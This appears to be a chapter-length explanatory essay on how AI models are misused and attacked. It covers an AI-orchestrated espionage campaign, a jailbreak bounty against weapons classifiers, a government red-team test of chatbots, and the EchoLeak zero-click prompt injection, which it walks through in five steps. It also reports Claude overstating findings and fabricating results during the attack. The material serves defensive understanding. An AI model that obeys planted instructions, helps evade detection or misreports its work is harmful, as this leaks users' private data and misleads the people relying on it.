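Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Logan Graham, head of the company's Frontier Red Team, gave more detail under oath to two congressional subcommittees in December 2025. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), garbles his sentence about timing, but he seems to have meant that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity.

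In *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, LaCasse reports that one congressman asked whether it had taken a human to discover the attack. Graham replied that the attack had set off a series of automated detection measures. However, the group had used an "obfuscation network" that hid which country it was working from and split the attack into smaller components, which partly evaded detection. Graham said that Anthropic's systems would have flagged the activity earlier if they had detected that the users were in China.

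Anthropic investigated for ten days after detecting the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. Afterwards it improved the classifiers that screen conversations for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

This kind of detection needs a history of requests, so some requests go through before it can work. Anthropic acknowledges that the deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign. A ban cuts off the attacker's access to the model but can't recover data already copied. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, but Anthropic doesn't say how many failed because of the targets' own security, Claude's mistakes or the bans.

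### Doubts about the evidence

Some security researchers thought the report overstated its claims and gave too little supporting detail. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as an attacker's network addresses, that let other organizations check whether the same group has attacked them. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements.

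Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the output was. Two critics quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* were harsher. The researcher Daniel Card called the affair a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could.

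Anthropic's own report supports part of this skepticism. According to the report, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 80–90% figure is also less impressive because some of the model's work was worthless.

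Anthropic holds the usage records, so the public can't independently check the percentage or the attribution to China. Graham repeated the company's account under oath, but his testimony isn't independent evidence for it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people interpret the case, since its report recommends that security teams use AI for defense. Its admission that customers had misused its product makes its account somewhat more credible.

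Beaumont's and Easterly's objections concern how much Claude added to what the group could have done with existing tools, not who attacked whom. Even if the operators were ordinary criminals, or the model did only half the work, the attacker would still be the user and the victims would still be outside the conversation.

### Similar cases before and since

GTG-1002 was not the first such case. In August, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large-scale extortion operation that used Claude Code. Anthropic says people directed that operation much more closely than the GTG-1002 campaign. In October, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reported that the company had banned ChatGPT accounts that were using the model to develop malware and were apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups.

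That autumn, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and were not gaining new offensive capabilities from its models. A month later, Anthropic called GTG-1002's campaign a fundamental shift. Anthropic also said that the group relied mostly on standard tools, so the two companies disagreed less than it seems. The change Anthropic saw was in how much of an attack the model could carry out.

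Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. Anthropic reports that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that reproduces much of the framework GTG-1002 had to build. The table compares GTG-1002 with three of the later operations, using Anthropic's figures.

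| Operation | Operators | Organizations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful of intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Mail records stolen from at least 8 organizations, among other thefts |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 | Access to or data from at least 3 |
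| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

The hacktivist's results are perhaps the most surprising, since one person got into at least 14 organizations, targeting European political parties, media and think tanks. But the counts aren't comparable enough to rank the operations, because Anthropic may know more about some than others, and a party's website is probably easier to break into than a defense ministry.

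GTG-20006 also automated its evasion of security products. Its AI agents checked whether the products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. A new detection normally slows an attacker down, but Anthropic warns that, at least in theory, a capable group could now get around detections faster than defenders can introduce them.

People still made the decisions that mattered most to them in these operations, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole. They also used familiar methods, including stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on unpatched devices. In both respects, these operations resembled GTG-1002.

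Some attackers now use stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner, instead of exposing an account of their own. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The attacker's requests appear under a legitimate customer's name, mixed in with that customer's ordinary traffic, and the customer pays for them. The attacker is still the user, because they write the requests and the model works for them. But the payment trail and part of the request history point to the customer, and a developer that shuts off the key also cuts off that customer.

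Attackers can use prompt injection to steal keys. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed, and the system revealed the keys it held. The group then used those keys to continue attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. Because the group was an outsider when it stole the keys and a user once it had them, the vendor and the model's developer faced different kinds of attack from the same people.

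In one attack that Ryu's group studied, a criminal uses a stolen password to log in to a programmer's ChatGPT account and changes the standing instructions so that the model writes code with security holes. The programmer keeps using the account, and in a test, 7 of 8 participants didn't notice the flaws. Although GTG-1002 also used accounts, this attack resembles prompt injection more than GTG-1002's campaign, because the model is working for an honest user when it does the damage.

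These cases don't show how common such operations are. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they aren't typical misuse. Guru's study covers more accounts and gives a less dramatic picture. Of the 832 banned accounts, 574 used AI to develop capabilities such as malware, while only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. But the share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase, according to the study.

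OpenAI's 2026 reports describe little that is comparable to GTG-1002. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, are mainly scams and covert influence operations, and include no hacking campaign. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media content for an influence operation and to automate its posting. Like GTG-1002, these users directed the model against people outside the conversation, but they didn't use it to break into systems.

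The difference between the companies' reports may reflect what each chose to publish, or which products hackers prefer. No single developer sees everything attackers do, and Anthropic can see only what they do with Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

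## The public contest to break a chatbot's weapons safeguards

Anthropic caught GTG-1002 only after some of its requests had gone through. For questions about chemical or biological weapons that is too late, because the answer itself may be what the attacker needs. Anthropic therefore built filters to stop such answers before users could read them, and paid outsiders to try to break the filters.

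*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters designed to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that each defeat a model's safeguards on the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. The researchers reason that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell when the model is wrong, so a trick that works on only one question would be of little use.

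### Two filters around the model

An input classifier reads the user's prompt and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

p = P(harmful | t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens written so far. If p rises above a threshold, the system cuts off the answer. As with a spam filter, a lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

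Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained mainly on artificial examples. A "constitution" lists permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers had a model without safety training write questions and answers in each category. They then translated and paraphrased these examples and reworked some in the style of known jailbreaks.

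With the filters in place, a jailbreak has to include an evasion attack. The user must get the question past one classifier and the answer past another, neither of which serves the user. The user also now has a payload to preserve, because a heavily disguised question may no longer produce a useful answer.

### The bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic first ran a bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that organizes such programs. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and described the system's design to them. Participants had to find a single method that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. Another language model graded each answer against a list of facts that a detailed answer should contain. An answer counted if it scored at least half the average score of a model without safeguards. A participant could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the method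 got the model to answer.

The public could then try a demonstration version from 3 to 10 February 2025. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Bug bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours in a week |
| Forbidden questions | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
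| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Participants who got every question answered | None | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, and 1 borderline case |

The hours are estimates from usage logs, and the bounty figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400 hours. The 339 appear to include only people who passed the first question, since Anthropic's chart shows the same number for that level.

Bounty participants submitted 113 reports. Nine of them got more than six questions answered in at least half the detail, but none got all ten. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They didn't count it because the classifier had worked, although the difference wouldn't matter to an attacker.

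The bounty's result is less impressive than it looks because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which would make it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

Nobody passed all eight levels of the public demonstration in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal. The participants had an easier task than a real attacker in two ways. They could quickly learn from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly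 triggered them.

Willison was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Whether he is right depends on how much help an attacker needs. The most successful bounty participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they call illustrative. But an attacker who already knows eight steps needs only two answers and has a 36% chance of getting both.

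### The successor system

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much such disguises reduced the model's performance. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that used these disguises. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that lowers the score even less.

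Their remedy was a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. It made the filtering about 50% more expensive, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. This check, called a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum much like the simple spam filter's, but it uses the model's internal activations instead of words. These are numbers the model has to compute anyway to write its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

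final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole arrangement adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model.

In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, which the researchers define as an attack that gets more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Testers of the older design had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would produce about 3.7 in 198,000. Even at that rate, if attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably more robust, but this result alone doesn't prove it.

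The result also depends on who does the testing. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system either. Expert testers outside the bounty found some, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### What honest users pay

The lenient version of the first system raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million honest requests. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, in which 0.38% is only 19. Anthropic reports that the increase was not statistically significant.

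The successor would have refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the original system. But when Cunningham's group rebuilt the older design with a smaller output classifier and different thresholds, the rebuilt version refused only 0.073%. The successor's refusal rate is about a third lower than that.

Even a filter that rarely refuses honest requests can refuse many of them for each attacker it stops. Suppose that for every million honest requests there are ten from people who want help with a weapon, and the filter stops 95% of those ten. At the older rate, it refuses 3,800 honest requests to stop 9.5 dangerous ones, or 400 for each dangerous request stopped. At the newer rate, it refuses about 53 for each. A developer might accept either ratio to prevent a chemical attack, but neither would make sense for a filter against rude jokes.

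False refusals affect some honest users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in them on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student is more likely to be wrongly refused than somebody planning a holiday. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where many requests are dual-use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe similar probes that Google DeepMind developed against cyber misuse. They consider it particularly difficult to stop harmful cybersecurity requests without also blocking honest ones. Their methods also don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, so the filter may wrongly refuse honest users while a persistent attacker can still get past it.

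### Who finds jailbreaks and who uses them

The bounty participants included academic researchers, university professors, contractors experienced in testing language models, and motivated newcomers. Anthropic selected them partly for their ethical judgment. Anyone who wanted the weapons information itself had little reason to apply and would have been a poor candidate.

Money was only part of why people took part. The bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour on average. The public demonstration opened with no prize, so its earliest participants must have had other reasons, perhaps curiosity, reputation or a wish to help. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It later added prizes for two runners-up, but only four of the 339 participants were paid. Anthropic also published the winners'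 names, which may be useful to someone who tests models for a living.

Contest participants also have different goals from criminals. Anthropic chose bounty questions whose answers would not be dangerous, so participants were trying to earn a passing grade. In many of the best reports, participants did this by exploiting the grader. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that earned points through sheer volume. Someone trying to make a weapon would gain little from either method.

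The same tendency appears when the bounty prompts go to other versions of the model. On a random sample, a version with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had changed what the questions meant. Most of these prompts would therefore have been useless to a criminal even without safeguards. The classifiers still added protection. Ordinary safety training lowered the share to 14%, an input classifier to 2% and both classifiers to 0.5%.

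The person who finds a jailbreak and the person who does harm with it may never meet. Finding one took the contest's participants many hours, but anybody can copy a published one in a minute. "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak meant to make ChatGPT ignore its rules, has a name because so many people passed it around. Someone who copies a jailbreak gets the result of hostile input written by the finder, who may be a hobbyist who only wanted to show that it could be done.

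A bounty pays the finder to tell the developer first, so that the developer can retrain its classifiers before the jailbreak spreads. It doesn't stop a criminal who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret. It also works only if finders have somewhere to report and expect a fair hearing. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complains that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete reporting routes for jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In his group's experience, developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

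### How serious a jailbreak is

Disputes about the seriousness of a jailbreak are hard to settle because no one in the conversation is a victim. A chatbot's answer to a forbidden question may cause no loss, since the answer may be wrong, the user may never act on it, or the same information may be in a library. By contrast, if a planted email makes an assistant leak sales figures, the owner of the mailbox can point to the loss.

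Anthropic's graders compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would write, which measures how much got past the filters but not whether it was true. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading did not reliably distinguish harmless knowledge from information somebody could act on. In the public demonstration, the grader was a safety-trained model, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question.

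By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks. It covers only attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari, in *Explained*, names the four things it scores:

- Capability gain: what the model will now do that it would otherwise refuse
- Capability scope: how wide-ranging or potent that help is
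- Ease of deployment: how little effort it takes to put the jailbreak to use
- Ease of discovery: how likely other people are to come across the method or repeat it

A jailbreak that makes a model explain something from a standard textbook would presumably score low on capability gain, however clever the method. The last two factors cover the difference between people who find a jailbreak and people who copy it. A jailbreak that took an expert a month to discover can be dangerous if anyone can use it once it is public.

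Anthropic had earlier published its own draft framework when it re-released Claude Fable 5. IT Brief New Zealand describes the draft as a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4, based on a similar set of four measures. A common scale could make disputes like Gleave's easier to resolve, although developers belong to the body that wrote the Forum's version. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

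All four factors concern what a jailbreak makes possible, which is useful to a developer who has to decide which jailbreak to fix before anybody is hurt. According to Kumari, Microsoft recommends judging an actual incident by its consequences, such as unauthorized access to data. This is more useful to an investigator, who has to establish what happened.

### Testing with copied jailbreaks

Benchmarks come closer to measuring the chances of an attacker who copies known jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, collected jailbreak techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and tried them on eight models whose weights are public. The attacker in their threat model sends a single text prompt and can't see inside the model, use tools, hold a gradual conversation or try again after a refusal. The benchmark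 therefore leaves out the persistence that won Anthropic's public demonstration, and anything an attacker could do by altering a model's weights.

The researchers started with 264 harmful requests in eleven categories, from defamation to indiscriminate weapons. They sent each request to the models in plain form and then wrapped in each of eleven jailbreaks. The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap, the fall in the share of safe answers:

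resilience gap = safe share without jailbreak − safe share with jailbreak

The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of requests even without a jailbreak, and to 18.65% of jailbroken ones, a difference of 7.57 percentage points.

The gap varied widely between models, averaging about 21 points for the three smaller ones. If the overall average weights all eight models equally, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. To explain this, Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust, may not understand the disguised request, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. A model that does the last would also refuse a harmless request disguised in the same way. The researchers also found that the language models they used as judges tended to classify safe answers as unsafe.

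### The US government's covert test

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, posed as malicious users of four chatbots for a report published on 18 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), they tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, randomly assigning two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four showed some resistance, such as refusing requests, but the investigators got past it and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

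Unlike Anthropic's bounty, this test covered products as the public used them, without the companies' knowledge. The GAO consulted experts and judged the resulting plans largely viable. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the agency concluded that malicious actors could have used the plans to cause grave harm.

That conclusion goes further than the test. The investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate these contributions. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring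 any gain in speed was outside its scope. Some answers contained errors, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match the intended event. An investigator with expert advisers can catch such mistakes more easily than the non-expert Sharma and colleagues worry about.

The results can't be used to rank the chatbots either, because each chatbot faced only one scenario, there were too few trials for statistical significance, and the GAO concealed which chatbot gave which answers. The contest also didn't test the weapons classifiers described above, even though Claude was one of the four chatbots. Those classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the scenarios involved a conventional bomb and the power grid.

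The companies' monitoring did little to stop the investigators. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO couldn't tell whether that was a safety measure or a fault.

All four companies said they had improved their safeguards or were still doing so. The versions tested were already old when the report came out. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the answers on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. The report contains no outside verification of this result. A replay also favors the newer model, because the investigators had developed those requests against an older system and a real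 attacker who was refused would try something else.

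## EchoLeak, an email that made an office assistant leak data

The people who tested Anthropic's filters typed their attacks into the chatbot themselves, as did the GAO's investigators. Until early 2023, research on hostile prompts mostly assumed this kind of attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who plants text where the model will find it while working for someone else, and who never talks to the model directly. They called this indirect prompt injection. The text could be on a web page that a search returns, in code that a programmer imports, or in an email to anyone whose assistant reads their mail.

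The researchers built a chat application on GPT-4 that could read and send email, with prepared messages in place of a real mailbox. One planted email made the application forward the attack to the user's contacts, whose own assistants could have passed it on. The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the web page a user had open. One page contained hidden instructions to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. When a researcher playing the user asked about the weather, the chatbot then asked about work and pen names, and finally offered a link that contained the user's name. The hidden instructions hadn't specified any of these tactics.

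At the time, Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a jailbreak, but jailbreaks still worked when Bing Chat read them on a web page. The filter apparently checked only what the user typed, so it protected Microsoft from its users but did not protect users from other attackers.

### From an outside email to private files

In June 2025, the startup Aim Security disclosed an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. Its discoverers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

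When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, documents, chats and internal websites for relevant passages. It then gives these passages to a language model together with the question. The attack had five steps:

1. An outsider sends the employee an email containing instructions. The outsider needs only the employee's address.
2. The email sits in the mailbox. The employee doesn't have to open it.
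3. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, for example about the company's rules on leave. Copilot's search returns the outsider's email along with internal documents.
4. The model reads all of this as one text and follows the email's instructions, which tell it to pick out the most sensitive information it has in front of it.
5. Copilot's answer includes the address of an image, with the stolen information written into the address. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request delivers the information to the outsider's server.

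Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans mail in the background. In Ravia's account, however, the email has no effect until Copilot retrieves it in response to a question.

The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the safeguards Copilot had along this path. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the browser could load images only from approved sites. The people who discovered the flaw got past each of these safeguards.

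Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the outsider had to get the information out through the answer it displayed. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists other ways to get data out, such as a link that the user clicks or a tool that writes to a public website. If the attacker can observe the effect of a tool call, whether the model makes the call can leak one bit of information. At that rate, a ten-digit account number would take 34 observations, since 2³⁴ is the first power of two above 10¹⁰.

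The outsider wrote the hostile input and would have received the leaked data. Copilot was serving the employee, an honest user who was also the victim. The leak would have mostly harmed the employee's organization, but also anyone whose personal details were in the files. The outsider had no account on the system, which only members of the organization can use.

### How serious it was, and whether anyone used it

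Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to the public record that GCVE (2025) reproduces. Both judged that an attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user.

They disagreed mainly about what the scoring system calls scope, i.e. whether a flaw in one component lets an attacker reach things that a different component is meant to protect. Microsoft judged that this flaw did. Under the standard formula, that judgment alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6. The rest of the difference comes from Microsoft's view that the attacker could also alter some data.

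The Aim researchers reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found related problems in May, according to Goldman. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that five months was on the very high side for a fix, partly because the right Microsoft teams first had to learn about this kind of flaw. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything.

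EchoLeak has no known victims. In the copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the "Exploited" field is marked "No". Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organizations at risk, but that there was no evidence anyone had targeted them. Outsiders can't check this, because Microsoft runs the service. A victim probably wouldn't have noticed the attack either, because the email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email as a source. When Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, they mean that it worked on a product in everyday use, not that criminals used it.

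The discoverers' claim to be first refers to EchoLeak needing no click from the user. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made the assistant collect information from the inbox and put it in a link, but the user still had to click the link. Willison (2025), in a blog entry about Ravia's post, counted about a dozen products in which people had already found leaks of this type. He wrote that the pattern appears whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

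Similar leaks have turned up since EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request carrying the data came from the service itself, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

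SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports a 2026 flaw in which the attacker put instructions in a link. When the user clicked it, the instructions reached Copilot as if the user had typed them. As in EchoLeak, the attacker was an outsider and the victim was an honest user, but teaching the model to distrust retrieved documents wouldn't have helped.

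In December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click email attacks on Copilot. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft had fixed all three by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks that used them. Each attack sent the data out by a different route. Blocking the route EchoLeak used therefore didn't fix the underlying weakness, that an outsider's email can direct an assistant with access to private files.

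### Borrowed permissions

The outsider can't open the company's files, so the attack goes through Copilot, which can open whatever the employee can. Microsoft writes that attacks of this kind rely on the application having the user's level of access.

Suppose the employee asks about next year's pay review, and Copilot requests a salary spreadsheet. The file server confirms that the employee may read the spreadsheet and releases it. This is the right decision, because Copilot is working for the employee at that point. But the model then reads the spreadsheet alongside the outsider's email, and nothing checks whose instructions it is following.

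Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that reaches protected resources through another program with more. Security engineers call the second program a "confused deputy" because it is tricked into misusing authority it legitimately holds.

The outsider gets only part of the access that these permissions allow. EchoLeak could take anything in the model's context, meaning the passages Copilot had retrieved, the chat so far and details such as the user's name. The same email could therefore have obtained far more from a finance director preparing an acquisition than from an employee who asked only about the cafeteria menu, although the sender's own access was the same in both cases.

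A strict rule would stop the borrowing. Let P(u) be the set of files the user may read and P(s) the set the email's sender may read. Whenever the email is in the model's context, the model could then use only the files that both may read:

allowed files = P(u) ∩ P(s)

For a stranger, P(s) is empty, so there would be nothing to steal. Ravia argues for a similar principle, that an email from outside should not be able to "relate to privileged data". But the rule would also stop Copilot from using an internal price list to answer a customer's email when an employee asks it to, and people buy office assistants for this sort of work. Reddy and Gujral describe a milder version of this trade-off. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts, which makes it safer but may cause it to miss relevant information. Other designs try to separate trusted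 from untrusted text while keeping the assistant more useful.

### Why refusal training doesn't solve it

In the EchoLeak email, the attacker asked Copilot to find information and include it in an answer, which is a routine task for Copilot. Refusal training doesn't teach a model to reject anything in that email. An honest user may well want a confidential file summarized or forwarded. The problem was who made the request, as with the emailed request for sales figures.

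If a model decides whether to refuse a request based only on its content, it will treat the same request from the employee and the outsider identically. It must either refuse the employee's legitimate request or carry out the outsider's. To treat them differently, it must also consider where the request came from. More training on forbidden subjects doesn't give the model that information, so a model that nobody could jailbreak might still leak the salary spreadsheet.

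Companies and researchers therefore treat the two problems separately. Microsoft lists "malicious prompts" and "poisoned content" as different threats, and *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes defenses against injection from the safety training that resists jailbreaks.

Refusal training does help when an outsider wants something the model should refuse to anyone. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to tell a user that they had won a gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. A model that reliably refuses to write scams would be less useful for that attack, but just as useful to an outsider who wants a summary of last week's email.

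Filters have trouble spotting injected instructions in office mail because it is full of instructions from one person to another. Ravia considers an email like EchoLeak's "inherently difficult" to detect, though not impossible. He adds that good data on real injections is scarce, which makes it hard to train a classifier.

### What the outsider can't see

An outsider usually doesn't know the user's question or see the reply, and can't see the other text in the model's context, such as the deployer's instructions and the retrieved documents.

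The email has no effect unless Copilot retrieves it, and the attacker doesn't know what the target will ask. The attacker could study the target and guess likely questions, but Ravia says this gives a relatively poor retrieval rate. His team instead made the email relevant to many everyday office topics.

Patience also helps. If each question has a probability p of bringing up the email, and the questions are independent, the chance that at least one of n questions does so is

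1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An outside attacker can't choose when the assistant retrieves the email, but often doesn't need to. If each question has a 1% chance of retrieving it, the chance that it is retrieved at least once in 100 questions is 63%. If the attacker sends the email to ten employees who each ask 100 questions, the chance is more than 99.99%. The 1% is an assumed figure, and retrieving the email doesn't guarantee that the model will obey it.

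An attack is less reliable when the attacker doesn't know what text will surround the planted instructions. Greshake and colleagues also tried to influence GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, by planting instructions in a software package. The attack was possible, but much less effective inside larger programs. The tool used proprietary rules to choose which pieces of code to show the model, so the researchers couldn't tell what would surround their text. Similarly, Ravia's team thought of a more precise way to get their email retrieved, but couldn't use it because they didn't know how Microsoft 365 Copilot's search engine represented text.

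The outsider's greatest handicap may be not seeing Copilot's reply. If no data arrives, the outsider can't tell whether a spam filter removed the email, Copilot never retrieved it or the model didn't follow its instructions. Each failure requires a different change to the attack.

An attacker can avoid much of this guesswork by practicing on their own Copilot account. Anyone with a subscription can email that account from an outside address, ask Copilot a question as the employee would, and read the reply. They can repeat this until the attack works before sending it to the real target. Goldman reports that Gruss and his colleagues spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. The practice account is monitored like any other user's, but the attacker needs it only for preparation.

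### Why researchers give the attacker full knowledge

Researchers often test defenses against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Pandya and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights and knows every filter around it and all the text in its context, including the user's request. They call this assumption "often unrealistic" but use it because it represents the strongest attack a user might face.

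The reasoning can be written in the notation of Hofer's group, where a is the attacker's text, f is everything else the model reads, C combines them and y is the response the attacker wants. An outsider who doesn't know f has to choose one text and hope that it works in as many situations as possible. An attacker who knows f can choose the best text for each situation. If E_f is the average over situations, then

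maxₐ E_f[P(y | C(f, a))] ≤ E_f[maxₐ P(y | C(f, a))]

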